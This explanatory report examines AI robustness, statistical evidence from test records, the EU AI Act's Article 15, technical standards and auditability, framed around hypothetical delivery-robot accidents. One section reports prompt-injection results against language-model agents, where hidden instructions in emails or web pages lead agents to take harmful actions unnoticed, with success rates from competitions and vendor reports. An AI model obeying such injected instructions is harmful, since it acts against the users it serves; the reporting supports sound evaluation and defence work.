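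### Unfamiliar distortions

Natural changes need other tests, and the older ones have become less informative. For years researchers used ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added blur, noise and simulated weather. Developers now train models on enormous collections of web images, many of them already blurred or noisy, so a good score may only mean that the training data included similar images.

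*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 image models on six artificial distortions that hardly occur on the web, each at five strengths. One large model correctly identified 99.8% of undistorted photographs. Its accuracy fell to 24.6% when assorted picture fragments covered parts of the photograph, but only to 88.2% when a checkerboard of lighter and darker squares covered it.

The researchers then trained the same model on the six distortions to check that the task was solvable, and its accuracy with the picture fragments rose from 24.6% to 67.4%. A maker could do the same to improve its test results, but the new score would be evidence about those six distortions, not about unfamiliar inputs in general. An expert who receives such a score should therefore ask what was in the training data.

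Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, but people outperformed every model on the strongest version of a distortion that breaks the picture into bent vertical lines. Models and people tended to get different images wrong. So a maker could truthfully claim that its detector is better than people on average, even when a claimant is right that it missed something obvious.

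### A medical model at a new hospital

Laboratory distortions are only proxies for the changes a product encounters in use, which may be mundane. Nolte and colleagues mention a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine whose images differ slightly from the old one's.

Epic Systems makes a program that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for the program. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked the program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a score of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.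 It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and about 88% of those stays involved no sepsis.

The drop may not be due entirely to different patients, because Epic had also defined the onset of sepsis differently. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures therefore describe the older version. Local training is a sensible response to distribution shift, but it gives each hospital a slightly different model, so test results from one hospital are only indirect evidence of how well the model works at another.

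### Agents and attackers who adapt

Language models increasingly work as agents that read emails and web pages and then take actions such as running code or sending money. The main robustness test for agents concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent will read.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded.

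Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. But they knew more about the agent's task than a real attacker usually would, and Dziemian and colleagues regard the measured success rates as an upper bound for single-step attacks of this kind. The organisers keep repeating the competition with new scenarios, so two scores from it may come from different tests. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), they had held further rounds up to August 2026.

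Fixed sets of old attacks are cheaper to run, but a low score on them can be badly misleading. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published several kinds of result in its safety report for Claude Fable 5.1. These are the figures for another of its models, Claude Opus 5, with extended reasoning switched on. (Newer Claude models have since appeared.)

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Result |
|---|---|
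| Fixed attacks, one try | 0.4% succeed |
| Fixed attacks, 15 tries | 4.8% chance of at least one success |
| Adaptive attacker, coding tasks, 200 tries per scenario | 2.68% of tries succeed, in 27 of 40 scenarios |
| Stronger adaptive attacker, same tasks | 90.93% of tries succeed, in 40 of 40 scenarios |
| Stronger adaptive attacker, with extra safeguards | 18.21% of tries succeed, in 40 of 40 scenarios |

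The first and fourth rows cover the same model, but the kind of tasks and the attacker differ. Anthropic points out that the stronger attacker had practised on the scenarios used in the test, which real attackers can seldom do, so the 91% figure does not predict what happens in use. It does show that the low score against the weaker attacker was due in large part to that attacker's weakness. The extra safeguards cut the attack success rate by four fifths, but a patient attacker still succeeded in every scenario.

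In the test of Fable 5.1, 56.87% of the stronger attacker's attempts succeeded. But Anthropic's software sends requests it flags as risky to an older model, which received about 64% of the requests in this test. All the successful attacks came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The score is therefore accurate for the product as tested, but it is weak evidence of how robust Fable 5.1 itself is.

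OpenAI's results also depend on the route of the attack. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly in a chat, but more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that agent studies are generally hard to compare, because each uses its own tasks, assumptions about the attacker and way of reporting.

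### What a clean record proves

Suppose the delivery robot completes 3,000 test crossings without a failure. Let $p$ be its true failure rate. If the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about $-3.0$. With 3,000 runs, the bound is 0.1%. "At 95% confidence" means that a robot with a failure rate above the bound would have passed the test less than 5% of the time, not that the robot has a 95% chance of being safe.

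Even if a clean test record shows that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, a large fleet could still fail many times a day. If a firm has 1,000 robots that each make 200 crossings a day, the fleet makes 200,000 crossings daily, and the clean record is compatible with anywhere from zero to 200 failures a day. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the firm would need 600,000 clean runs, which is as many crossings as the fleet makes in three days.

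The bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. If 150 of the 3,000 crossings took place in snow, the bound for snow is 3/150, or 2%. If none did, the test gives no bound for snow. Prompt-injection testing offers another example. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. Even if those attempts had been independent, the bound on the success rate in that environment would have been 1.5%. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

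The runs can just as easily fail to be independent. If the firm tests 30 crossings 100 times each, and a robot that copes with a crossing once nearly always copes with it again, the 3,000 runs provide only about as much evidence as 30 independent runs, and the bound is close to 10%.

In Anthropic's browser test, Fable 5.1 with full safeguards withstood all ten attack attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Treating the 1,100 attempts as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 0.27% on the attack success rate, while counting only the 110 scenarios gives 2.7%. The second figure is safer because attempts within a scenario do not appear to be independent. With the safeguards off, 29 attempts succeeded, all in 10 scenarios, whereas 29 independent successes would have been spread over about 26. Both bounds also assume that future attacks will resemble those in the test, which the testers developed against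 an older model, but attackers are free to use different ones.

A firm can also get a clean record by repeating a test until the robot passes. A robot that fails on 0.1% of crossings has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-run test. If the firm repeats the test 20 times, the chance of at least one pass is 64%. Anyone who sees only the record of that pass will draw the wrong conclusion, so an expert needs to know about the other 19 tests.

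### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Many researchers believe that adversarial training makes a model worse on ordinary images. If so, the robot would miss fewer people when someone is deliberately trying to fool it, but more people in normal use.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the theoretical argument in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Suppose one cue, such as a person's outline, gives the right answer 95% of the time, and no faint alteration can change it. Suppose the image's texture also contains 600 faint cues with independent errors, each pointing the right way by only a tenth of a standard deviation. Each faint cue is barely better than guessing, but their average points the right way by $0.1\times\sqrt{600}\approx2.4$ of its own standard deviations, so it is correct more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every faint cue by two tenths of a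 standard deviation can make the average wrong more than 99% of the time. A model that has to withstand this attacker must rely on the outline, which limits its accuracy to about 95%. With these numbers, their theorem implies that any classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

Real photographs may not be like this, so the loss of accuracy has to be measured. Bunzel found that the 30 robust ImageNet models averaged 73.12% on unaltered images, which is 17.88 points below the best ordinary model, 9.48 below the median one, and 8.52 below ordinary models with the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers and connections). The last comparison is the fairest, because the best ordinary model may owe its lead to a better design. Across all four tests in the first table above, the average gap between robust models and matched ordinary ones ranged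 from 3.5 to 17.5 points. About half of those matches used a similar architecture instead of the same one. With exact matches only, the range is 4.0 to 14.0 points. The ordinary models' scores also come from published work with varying training methods, which could account for some of the gap.

Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from the usual definition of robustness, which can penalise a model for answering correctly when an alteration to the input changes the correct answer. The gap has also been narrowing. In Bunzel's data, robust ImageNet models trailed the best ordinary model by an average of 25 points in 2019 and under 14 in 2024, and in two of the four tests one robust model slightly outscored its matched ordinary model.

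The loss of accuracy may also depend on the kind of robustness. When Li and colleagues trained their model on the six distortions, its accuracy on undistorted photographs fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. Present methods for withstanding faint pixel changes clearly reduce accuracy, but nobody has shown that this loss is unavoidable on real photographs. A maker who says that a more robust detector would have been less accurate should therefore be able to show the comparison for its own detector.

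### How the choice of metric can flatter a model

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) gives the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". If two people in a thousand have melanoma, an app that always answers "no melanoma" would be 99.8% accurate without detecting a single case. The paper describes four decisions behind any such claim: which metrics to use, how to weigh them, what data to measure them on and what score to accept. Each involves a judgement about which errors matter.

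Makers have at least as much choice in which robustness score to quote, partly because the score depends on how many tries an attacker gets. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. A reader cannot calculate the last figure from the first, because a hundred independent tries at 4.7% each would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time.

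The choice of task matters as much. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The headline is fair to the browser test, but the stronger attacker succeeded against the same model in all 40 coding scenarios. Makers also differ in what they publish. In a 2026 comparison, VentureBeat lists prompt-injection tests on four kinds of task for Anthropic, one score on one kind of task for OpenAI and none for Google. Critics can quote more bad results from a company that publishes more tests, but that is a poor reason to think its product is less robust.

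The same metric name can refer to different measures. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines "effective robustness" as accuracy under shift divided by original accuracy, and notes that Taori and colleagues used the term differently. Under the 2026 definition, the robot's first detector, which is 98% accurate on dry streets and 89% accurate in snow, scores 91%. The modified detector, which is 92% and 87% accurate, scores 95%, so it looks more robust even though it misidentifies more scenes in both kinds of weather.

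### What an expert witness could say

Suppose the passer-by in version (b), the accident in snow, sues, and the maker presents its 3,000 test crossings without a failure, 150 of them in snow. Its expert could truthfully testify that this version of the software had no failures in those runs. If the runs were independent and typical of the streets where the robots work, the expert could add, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1% overall and below 2% in snow. That would not justify testifying that the robot is safe in snow. The record would also give little reason to doubt that the robot failed on the day of the accident, since a fleet of this size could fail many times a day and still have passed the test.

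In version (a), the maker might offer its detector's accuracy under attack as evidence, and an expert would have to explain that the figure does not cover printed patterns. The claimant's expert has an easier task, because a single demonstration that the pattern hides a person proves the weakness exists, whereas no number of failed attempts to fool the detector could rule it out.

The most useful test for either side may be one run after the accident. An expert could restage the crossing 100 times with small changes in light, snowfall and the person's position. If the robot failed 40 times, the expert could say that it fails in roughly 30% to 50% of crossings of that kind, but not how often such crossings occur. The evidence is relevant only if the test robot runs the same software, with the same settings, as the robot in the accident. The maker may have updated every robot by the time of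 the trial, so the expert will need a copy of the old version and a record showing that it was the one in use.

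## Robustness in technical standards and the EU AI Act

An expert who can testify that the robot fails in 30% to 50% of crossings like the one in the accident still needs a benchmark for that figure. Engineers would look for one in technical standards, and lawyers in the EU AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which requires the systems it classes as high-risk to be robust. Both the standards and the Act contain definitions and general duties but no maximum failure rate. Those definitions and duties differ even on whether robustness covers deliberate attacks.

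### How the main documents define robustness

In ISO/IEC 22989, their AI vocabulary, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC define robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". No robot can do that. For example, a robot that detects people with a camera can't detect them when the camera is covered. "Performance" is also ambiguous, because software engineers typically use it to mean speed, according to arc42, a reference site on software quality. A related standard, ISO/IEC 25059, refers instead to "functional correctness", meaning that the output is right.

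ISO/IEC (2025) distinguish two kinds of robustness in a draft of 24029-3, a standard for testing neural networks with statistics. The tester first describes the domain, the range of inputs the system is intended for. In-domain robustness concerns unusual inputs inside that range, including outliers and adversarial examples. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns inputs from outside it, and also familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions. For a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany, a poor microphone is an in-domain problem, while an Austrian speaker is out of distribution. Snow could be either for the delivery robot, depending on whether the maker designed it for winter streets.

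The tester must also set a threshold before the test, and the system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than that. ISO/IEC require a justification for the threshold but don't specify a number. The draft still improves on the bare definition because a maker who follows it must commit in writing to a domain, a list of disturbances and a tolerance, and must test meaningful combinations, such as snow at night, as well as each disturbance alone. An expert can later compare the accident with these commitments and tests. Such tests can demonstrate robustness but not prove it, and ISO/IEC (2023) require the formal methods described in 24029-2 for proof.

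The US standards agency NIST uses a more modest definition. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, takes its wording from another ISO/IEC document, in which a robust system maintains its performance "under a variety of circumstances". A robot can achieve this, but the definition doesn't specify which circumstances. NIST adds that a system in an unexpected setting should behave in ways that minimise harm to people. A robot that stops in front of the mirror and calls its supervisor does well by this measure, although it has stopped delivering. ISO/IEC's draft similarly accepts a handover to a human operator as one way of achieving robustness. NIST is revising its framework.

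The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI gives the broadest notion of robustness in its 2019 ethics guidelines, which Nolte and colleagues trace as a forerunner of the Act. Under these guidelines, developers should prevent risks so that a system reliably behaves as intended, even if its surroundings change or people or other machines interact with it adversarially. The heading "technical robustness and safety" covers resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. The guidelines are not binding and set no tolerance for any of these.

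The white paper by Delseny and colleagues distinguishes global from local robustness. Global robustness is a system's ability to perform its intended function when inputs are abnormal or unknown. Local robustness is its ability to give equivalent responses to similar inputs. (The white paper also uses "global" in the different sense mentioned earlier.) The robot that misses the person behind the mirror lacks global robustness, and a detector whose answer flips when faint speckle appears lacks local robustness. Like its mathematical counterpart, local robustness does not require the answers to be right. The white paper covers only models that finish learning before use and leaves out cybersecurity.

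Standards and guidelines classify adversarial examples differently. ISO/IEC's draft puts them under robustness and the 2019 guidelines put them under "technical robustness and safety", but NIST lists them among common security concerns.

### Accuracy, reliability and other related properties

NIST separates robustness from five properties that people often confuse with it. The meanings below follow its framework, and the examples are invented.

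| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Results are close to the true values | The detector is right about 98% of images from dry streets |
| Robustness | Performance holds up in varied circumstances | The detector is nearly as accurate in snow |
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | The robot completes a month of dry-weather deliveries without a failure |
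| Resilience | The system withstands an unexpected adverse event or returns to normal after it | Mud hits the lens, and the robot slows down until a wiper has cleaned it |
| Safety | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | The robot hurts nobody, even if it often stops without need |
| Cybersecurity | Attackers cannot gain access to the system, alter it or disable it | Nobody can take over the robot's steering |

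A product can have one of these properties and lack another. The robot that worked perfectly for a dry month may be useless in January. A robot that never leaves the depot is safe, but it is neither accurate nor reliable. A robot that works in all weather may still let a stranger log in and drive it away.

But the boundaries between these terms are not fixed. ISO/IEC 25059 treats robustness as a part of reliability, whereas NIST lists them side by side. The meaning of resilience is even less settled. A draft standard, ISO/IEC 9837 (2024), defines it as the ability to provide the required capability when faced with adversity, and the requirement under adversity can differ from the normal one. A robot that moves through snow at half speed could therefore count as resilient. Anyone who relies on one of these terms in a contract or an expert report should state which definition applies.

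### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The AI Act does not define robustness. Its rules on robustness are in Article 15, which applies to high-risk AI systems. The provider, the party that develops a system or markets it under its own name, must comply with them. The European Commission's *Article 15* page has all five paragraphs of the article. The Act's recitals, a preamble that guides interpretation but creates no duties, add some detail. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* prints the relevant recitals next to the article.

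Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. Recital 74 ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A robot for a fenced factory yard could therefore need less robustness than one that drives past a school.

**Paragraph 2** tasks the Commission with encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods, but places no duty on providers. Tamponi and colleagues read it as an acknowledgement that such methods are still lacking.

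Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. That paragraph doesn't cover robustness, but Article 13 requires the instructions to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested.

Paragraph 4 contains the main robustness duty. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75 gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. A robot that parks itself when heavy snow begins could therefore meet the duty without having to detect people in snow.

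The paragraph also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or to reduce the risk of them as far as possible. This rule covers only some of the shifts that robots cause themselves. If pedestrians learn to step out closer to a robot whose model is frozen, the rule doesn't apply because the model is no longer learning, and only the general duty of resilience remains.

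Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires a system to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws". "Model flaws" doesn't belong in this list, because a model can be flawed whether or not anyone attacks it.

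### Accidents and attacks

Nolte and colleagues read paragraphs 4 and 5 as assigning unintentional causes of poor performance to robustness and attacks to cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both and distinguish them with an adjective, so a computer scientist who testifies about "adversarial robustness" is discussing what the Act calls cybersecurity. The expert group had kept accidents and attacks together in 2019.

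Whether a problem is classed as one of robustness or cybersecurity affects how a provider can show compliance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, added a rule for systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. If such a system meets the conditions of that law, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Under recital 77, the provider's risk assessment for the Cyber Resilience Act should still consider adversarial attacks and data poisoning. No equivalent rule exists for robustness, so the provider must show separately that the system can handle accidental disturbances.

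Nolte and colleagues also point out that paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Suppose a second sensor would let the robot detect people in snow but would raise its price by a fifth. If competing robots lack such a sensor, the provider could argue that an appropriate level doesn't require it. But "as resilient as possible" seems to require it anyway, unless an expensive measure counts as impossible. The Commission's non-binding summary of the article omits "as possible". The two phrases would be consistent if cost and the state of the art limited what is "possible", but the article doesn't include such a limit.

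The Act places its duty on systems, but most research tests models. As the stroller accident showed, a product can be safe despite a model failure, or dangerous even though its model works. Leaderboard scores are therefore only indirect evidence of whether a system complies with Article 15.

The words "consistently" and "lifecycle" in paragraph 1 are also undefined. "Consistently" could mean that average accuracy stays level over the years, or that the system treats the same scene the same way each time. The "lifecycle" could end when the provider stops issuing updates or when the last robot goes out of service, which may be years later. ISO/IEC's draft divides the lifecycle into stages from inception to retirement and calls for robustness checks during operation. A European standard could clarify "lifecycle" in the same way.

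### The four robot accidents under Article 15

Article 15 will not apply directly to the delivery robot, for reasons explained below, but the EU's machinery rules will have to reflect it. The four accidents are a useful test of whether the article's categories work.

In version (a), the prankster's pattern is an adversarial example, which paragraph 5 names, so the failure seems to fall under cybersecurity. That classification depends on intent, because paragraph 5 refers to an *attempt* to alter the system's behaviour. If a shop had hung up the same pattern as decoration, the same failure would fall under robustness. Nobody could use the robot's logs to distinguish the two cases, because the camera would have received the same pixels in both. Starship blamed the Tallinn collision partly on an illuminated advertisement. On that account, the failure falls under robustness, since the advertiser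 presumably did not intend to affect the robot.

An engineer would protect the detector against the pattern whatever its cause. But a provider that relies on the Cyber Resilience Act would want the failure to count as an attack, so the division by cause could matter a good deal to that provider.

Nobody attacks the robot in version (b), so paragraph 5 is irrelevant. Paragraph 4 also fits awkwardly, because snow is hardly an error, a fault or an inconsistency in the environment. Recital 75 adds "unexpected situations", but snow is expected in Helsinki. If the provider sold the robot for use in northern winters, its failure to detect people in snow is better described as insufficient accuracy for the intended purpose. If the provider sold it for dry cities and a customer took it north, the failure is one of robustness, and the provider should have considered making the robot stop.

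Version (c) fits these rules worst. The retrained model is as accurate as the old one, and no error, fault or attack has occurred in the ordinary sense. The closest rule is the duty to perform consistently. The provider has complied if that duty refers to average accuracy, but not if it refers to individual scenes, because the old model would have detected this person. Almost any retraining changes some answers, so applying the duty to individual scenes would make it very hard to improve a model. It could be reasonable to apply it that way only to changes that create a new danger. If someone had planted bad images in the new training sample, the case would fall under paragraph 5 as data poisoning.

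The mirror in version (d) is an unexpected situation that arises from the robot's interaction with a person, so paragraph 4 covers it. The fail-safe mechanism in recital 75 is the natural remedy, provided the robot can recognise the image as unfamiliar. But the Act requires only as much resilience as possible, so the provider can still argue that no available alarm would have worked. If the passer-by was carrying the mirror to confuse the robot, the failure would fall under cybersecurity.

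The split works well enough for clear attacks and clear accidents. It works less well when the cause is unknown, and it does not clearly cover a change in the model itself.

### One general standard or many specific ones

Article 15 leaves the details to harmonised standards. These are European technical standards, and once the EU has cited them in its Official Journal, a product that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission's Joint Research Centre favours a small number of general, or "horizontal", requirements for all kinds of AI, with rules for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. It also expects the general requirements to be clear enough to apply in practice. Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible to write robustness requirements that are both this general and this clear.

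They argue that the right test depends on the use, the data and the model. They compare two studies of neural networks that look for disease in medical images. One network detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, and its testers used six kinds of adversarial attack. The other detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its testers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American images. Both groups compared the same performance score before and after the disturbance, yet neither test would have revealed the weakness that the other was designed to find. Either test would satisfy a standard that merely required "a robustness test" for either product.

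The Commission's formal request to the standards bodies supports this argument. The Commission asks for verifiable specifications, and for at least a range of technical options with guidance on when to use them.

There are also good reasons for general wording. A law that covers recruitment software, X-ray analysis and robots cannot list every specific disturbance, such as snow, mirrors and printed patterns. Specific tests also age quickly, as ImageNet-C did, and if a standard names its distortions, makers can train on them. Tamponi and colleagues accept that horizontal standards are more efficient to develop and maintain. They propose keeping these standards for shared terms and principles, adding lists of likely disturbances for each field, and running a repository of tests that providers can help to update. The repository would keep the tests current, but providers would have an interest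 in suggesting tests that their own products pass.

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, show how far general wording can go. They turn the Act's demand for robustness into seven checks:

- stress tests with extreme loads or unusual cases
- detection of changes in the data
- deliberate fault injection
- backup components
- simulated attacks
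- a way to hand control to a human
- a comparison of the model's confidence with its actual performance

The list is useful to an auditor, but most of the checks establish only that a provider has run a test or installed a safeguard, and do not require the system to reach a particular result. For example, the robot's maker could satisfy the check for stress tests by testing the robot in a single snow shower.

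General wording is defensible for the choice of test, because the maker usually knows the product best and fixed lists of tests go out of date. It is much harder to defend for the tolerance, because a maker who may choose how many pedestrians the robot can miss has no reason to choose a demanding figure. Sector standards should at least set a maximum rate for failures that injure people.

### Where the law stands

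None of the Article 15 duties apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. Accounts differ on when it did so. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them, is dated 8 July 2026. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. A text from the Council of the European Union (2026) dates the European Parliament's position to 16 June, which may be why some accounts give an earlier date.

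The duties now apply from **2 December 2027** for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from **2 August 2028** for AI in products already subject to the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I. An AI system in the second group is high-risk if it is a product or a product's safety component, and the product must be assessed by an outside body. The 2026 regulation excludes software that serves only convenience or efficiency, but includes any component whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a maker could not exempt its pedestrian detector by describing it as a tool for faster deliveries.

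A delivery robot is most likely machinery, which the 2026 regulation removed from the list of products to which Article 15 applies directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as moving the protection, not dropping it. That is a fair description of the plan, but the Commission still has to write the requirements, and their wording may differ from Article 15. For other products, the Commission may limit specific duties, including those in Article 15, where existing product law gives equivalent protection.

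A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant deadline may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Article 15 may therefore not apply to a machine that was bought new in 2029 and injures someone. How much this weakens a claim for compensation depends on liability law, which has its own tests.

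The standards are further behind than the law. The standards bodies originally had until 30 April 2025 to deliver them. By October 2026 they had published only EN 18286, which covers quality management, the way a provider organises its work. The drafts on accuracy and robustness, in the prEN 18229 series, were unfinished. The delay makes it harder for some manufacturers to avoid outside assessment. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the 2026 regulation, the maker of a high-risk system can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems, including robustness.

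Makers of machinery will be able to rely on the AI Act's standards until the machinery regulation has its own, but the AI Act's standard on robustness does not exist yet. ISO/IEC 24029-3 is not a substitute, because it covers only neural networks and a maker who follows it gains no presumption of compliance with the Act. ISO/IEC also list it as still under development, although voting on the draft has closed.

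## Auditability and the records it depends on

Even if a standard set a maximum failure rate for delivery robots, somebody would still have to find out whether a particular robot exceeded it, what its software did on the day of an accident, and what its maker had tested beforehand. Auditability is the extent to which an outsider can answer those questions. It is separate from robustness, because a robot that fails often can be easy to examine, and one that works well for years can leave no evidence to check.

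### How the definitions differ

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of AI systems to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout their lifecycle. Auditability covers whatever makes that assessment, or audit, possible, such as accessible data, documents and logs.

Delseny and colleagues define auditability more narrowly, as the extent to which an independent person can examine a system's development and verification. This definition omits the system's operation, so a robot with excellent design files and no logs would do well. An investigator could learn from those files that the training images lacked snow, but not what happened at the crossing. The omission probably matters less for airliners, because they carry flight recorders.

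Cobbe and colleagues prefer the word "reviewability". *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) calls for records and logs at each step of a decision process, including the steps people carry out, so that a reviewer can assess both a single decision and the whole process. Their approach is closest to what an injured person needs, because an accident usually results from one decision. The paper doesn't give a fixed list of records, since the right ones depend on the system, its field and its purpose.

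*Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020) says auditability technologies are meant to let third parties and regulators supervise, challenge or monitor a model's operation. For AI agents, the practical test of auditability is often whether someone can reconstruct which tools the agent used, on whose instructions and with what result.

A city that buys "auditable" robots without defining the term could therefore receive design documents, logs or both. It would want both if there were a claim about an accident.

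### Explainability, transparency, traceability and accountability

A system can be auditable even if nobody can explain its outputs. Suppose the robot's maker has kept the training images, every version of the detector, the test reports and the camera image from the moment of the accident. An examiner can run the version the robot was using on that image, confirm that it outputs "no person" and establish that the training set contained no images of snow. The examiner still can't say which features of the image led the network to its answer. That may not matter much to the legal claim, because repeated failures in restaged crossings are evidence that the product is dangerous even if nobody can explain them.

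A system can also be explainable even though nobody can audit what it did. Delseny and colleagues give decision trees as an example of explainable models. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, and the explanation is the list of tests and their results. An older robot, for example, might brake if an object is less than two metres away, lies in its path and is not moving away. Anyone can follow that rule. But if the maker overwrote the old software with each update and kept no logs, nobody can establish whether the limit on the day of an accident was two metres or one, or what distance the sensor measured.

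Transparency is the availability of information about a system. It neither guarantees auditability nor is necessary for it. A firm could publish its source code and still have no record of an accident, while another could tell the public nothing but give a court's expert full access. Traceability is the narrower ability to follow an output back to the input, the model version and ultimately the training data. An audit of an accident requires traceability, but the maker must also give the examiner access to the system.

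Accountability concerns people and firms. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws partly on the work of the political scientist Mark Bovens. In his account, an actor is accountable if it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to a forum, which can question it, judge it and possibly impose sanctions. In a lawsuit over the robot, the maker is the actor and the court is the forum. Good records help a forum judge an actor, but keeping them doesn't create a forum where none exists. Cooper and colleagues also warn about the problem of "many hands", in which so many parties contribute to a harm that nobody can say who is responsible. This could happen with the robot even if the camera supplier, the model's developer and the robot's maker all kept complete records.

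### What an examiner of the robot accident needs

An examiner of the delivery robot accident would ask for seven things.

| Item | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data provenance (where the training images came from and who labelled them) | Whether the training set covered snow, mirrors or the type of street in question | Whether a gap in the data caused this failure |
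| Model version and settings | Which software ran at the time, with which confidence threshold | Whether that software was safe |
| Test reports | What the maker tested and what it knew before the accident | How the robot performs in conditions nobody tested |
| Sensor inputs | What the camera and distance sensors received | What the software made of it |
| Logs | What the system detected, decided and did, and when | Anything the maker chose not to log |
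| Change history | Whether an update altered the robot's behaviour | Whether the older behaviour was better overall |
| Access to rerun the model | Whether the failure repeats, and what makes it disappear | How often such conditions occur on the street |

The records are much more useful together than separately. If an examiner runs the stored version on the stored image and gets the logged output, each of the three records supports the others. If the output differs, the image, the version or the log is probably wrong, or the robot ran with settings that nobody recorded.

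The most useful records differ between versions of the accident. In version (a), the sensor inputs matter most, because a stored image shows the printed pattern even if the prankster has since taken it down. In version (b), a claimant would start with data provenance and test reports, which show whether the maker sold a robot for winter streets without training or testing it on winter images. In version (c), where the model was retrained, an examiner needs a change history and a working copy of the old model. An examiner who has only the current model can show that it misses this person, but not that the old one would have detected her. In version (d), the logs should show whether the robot had an alarm for unfamiliar inputs and whether it went off.

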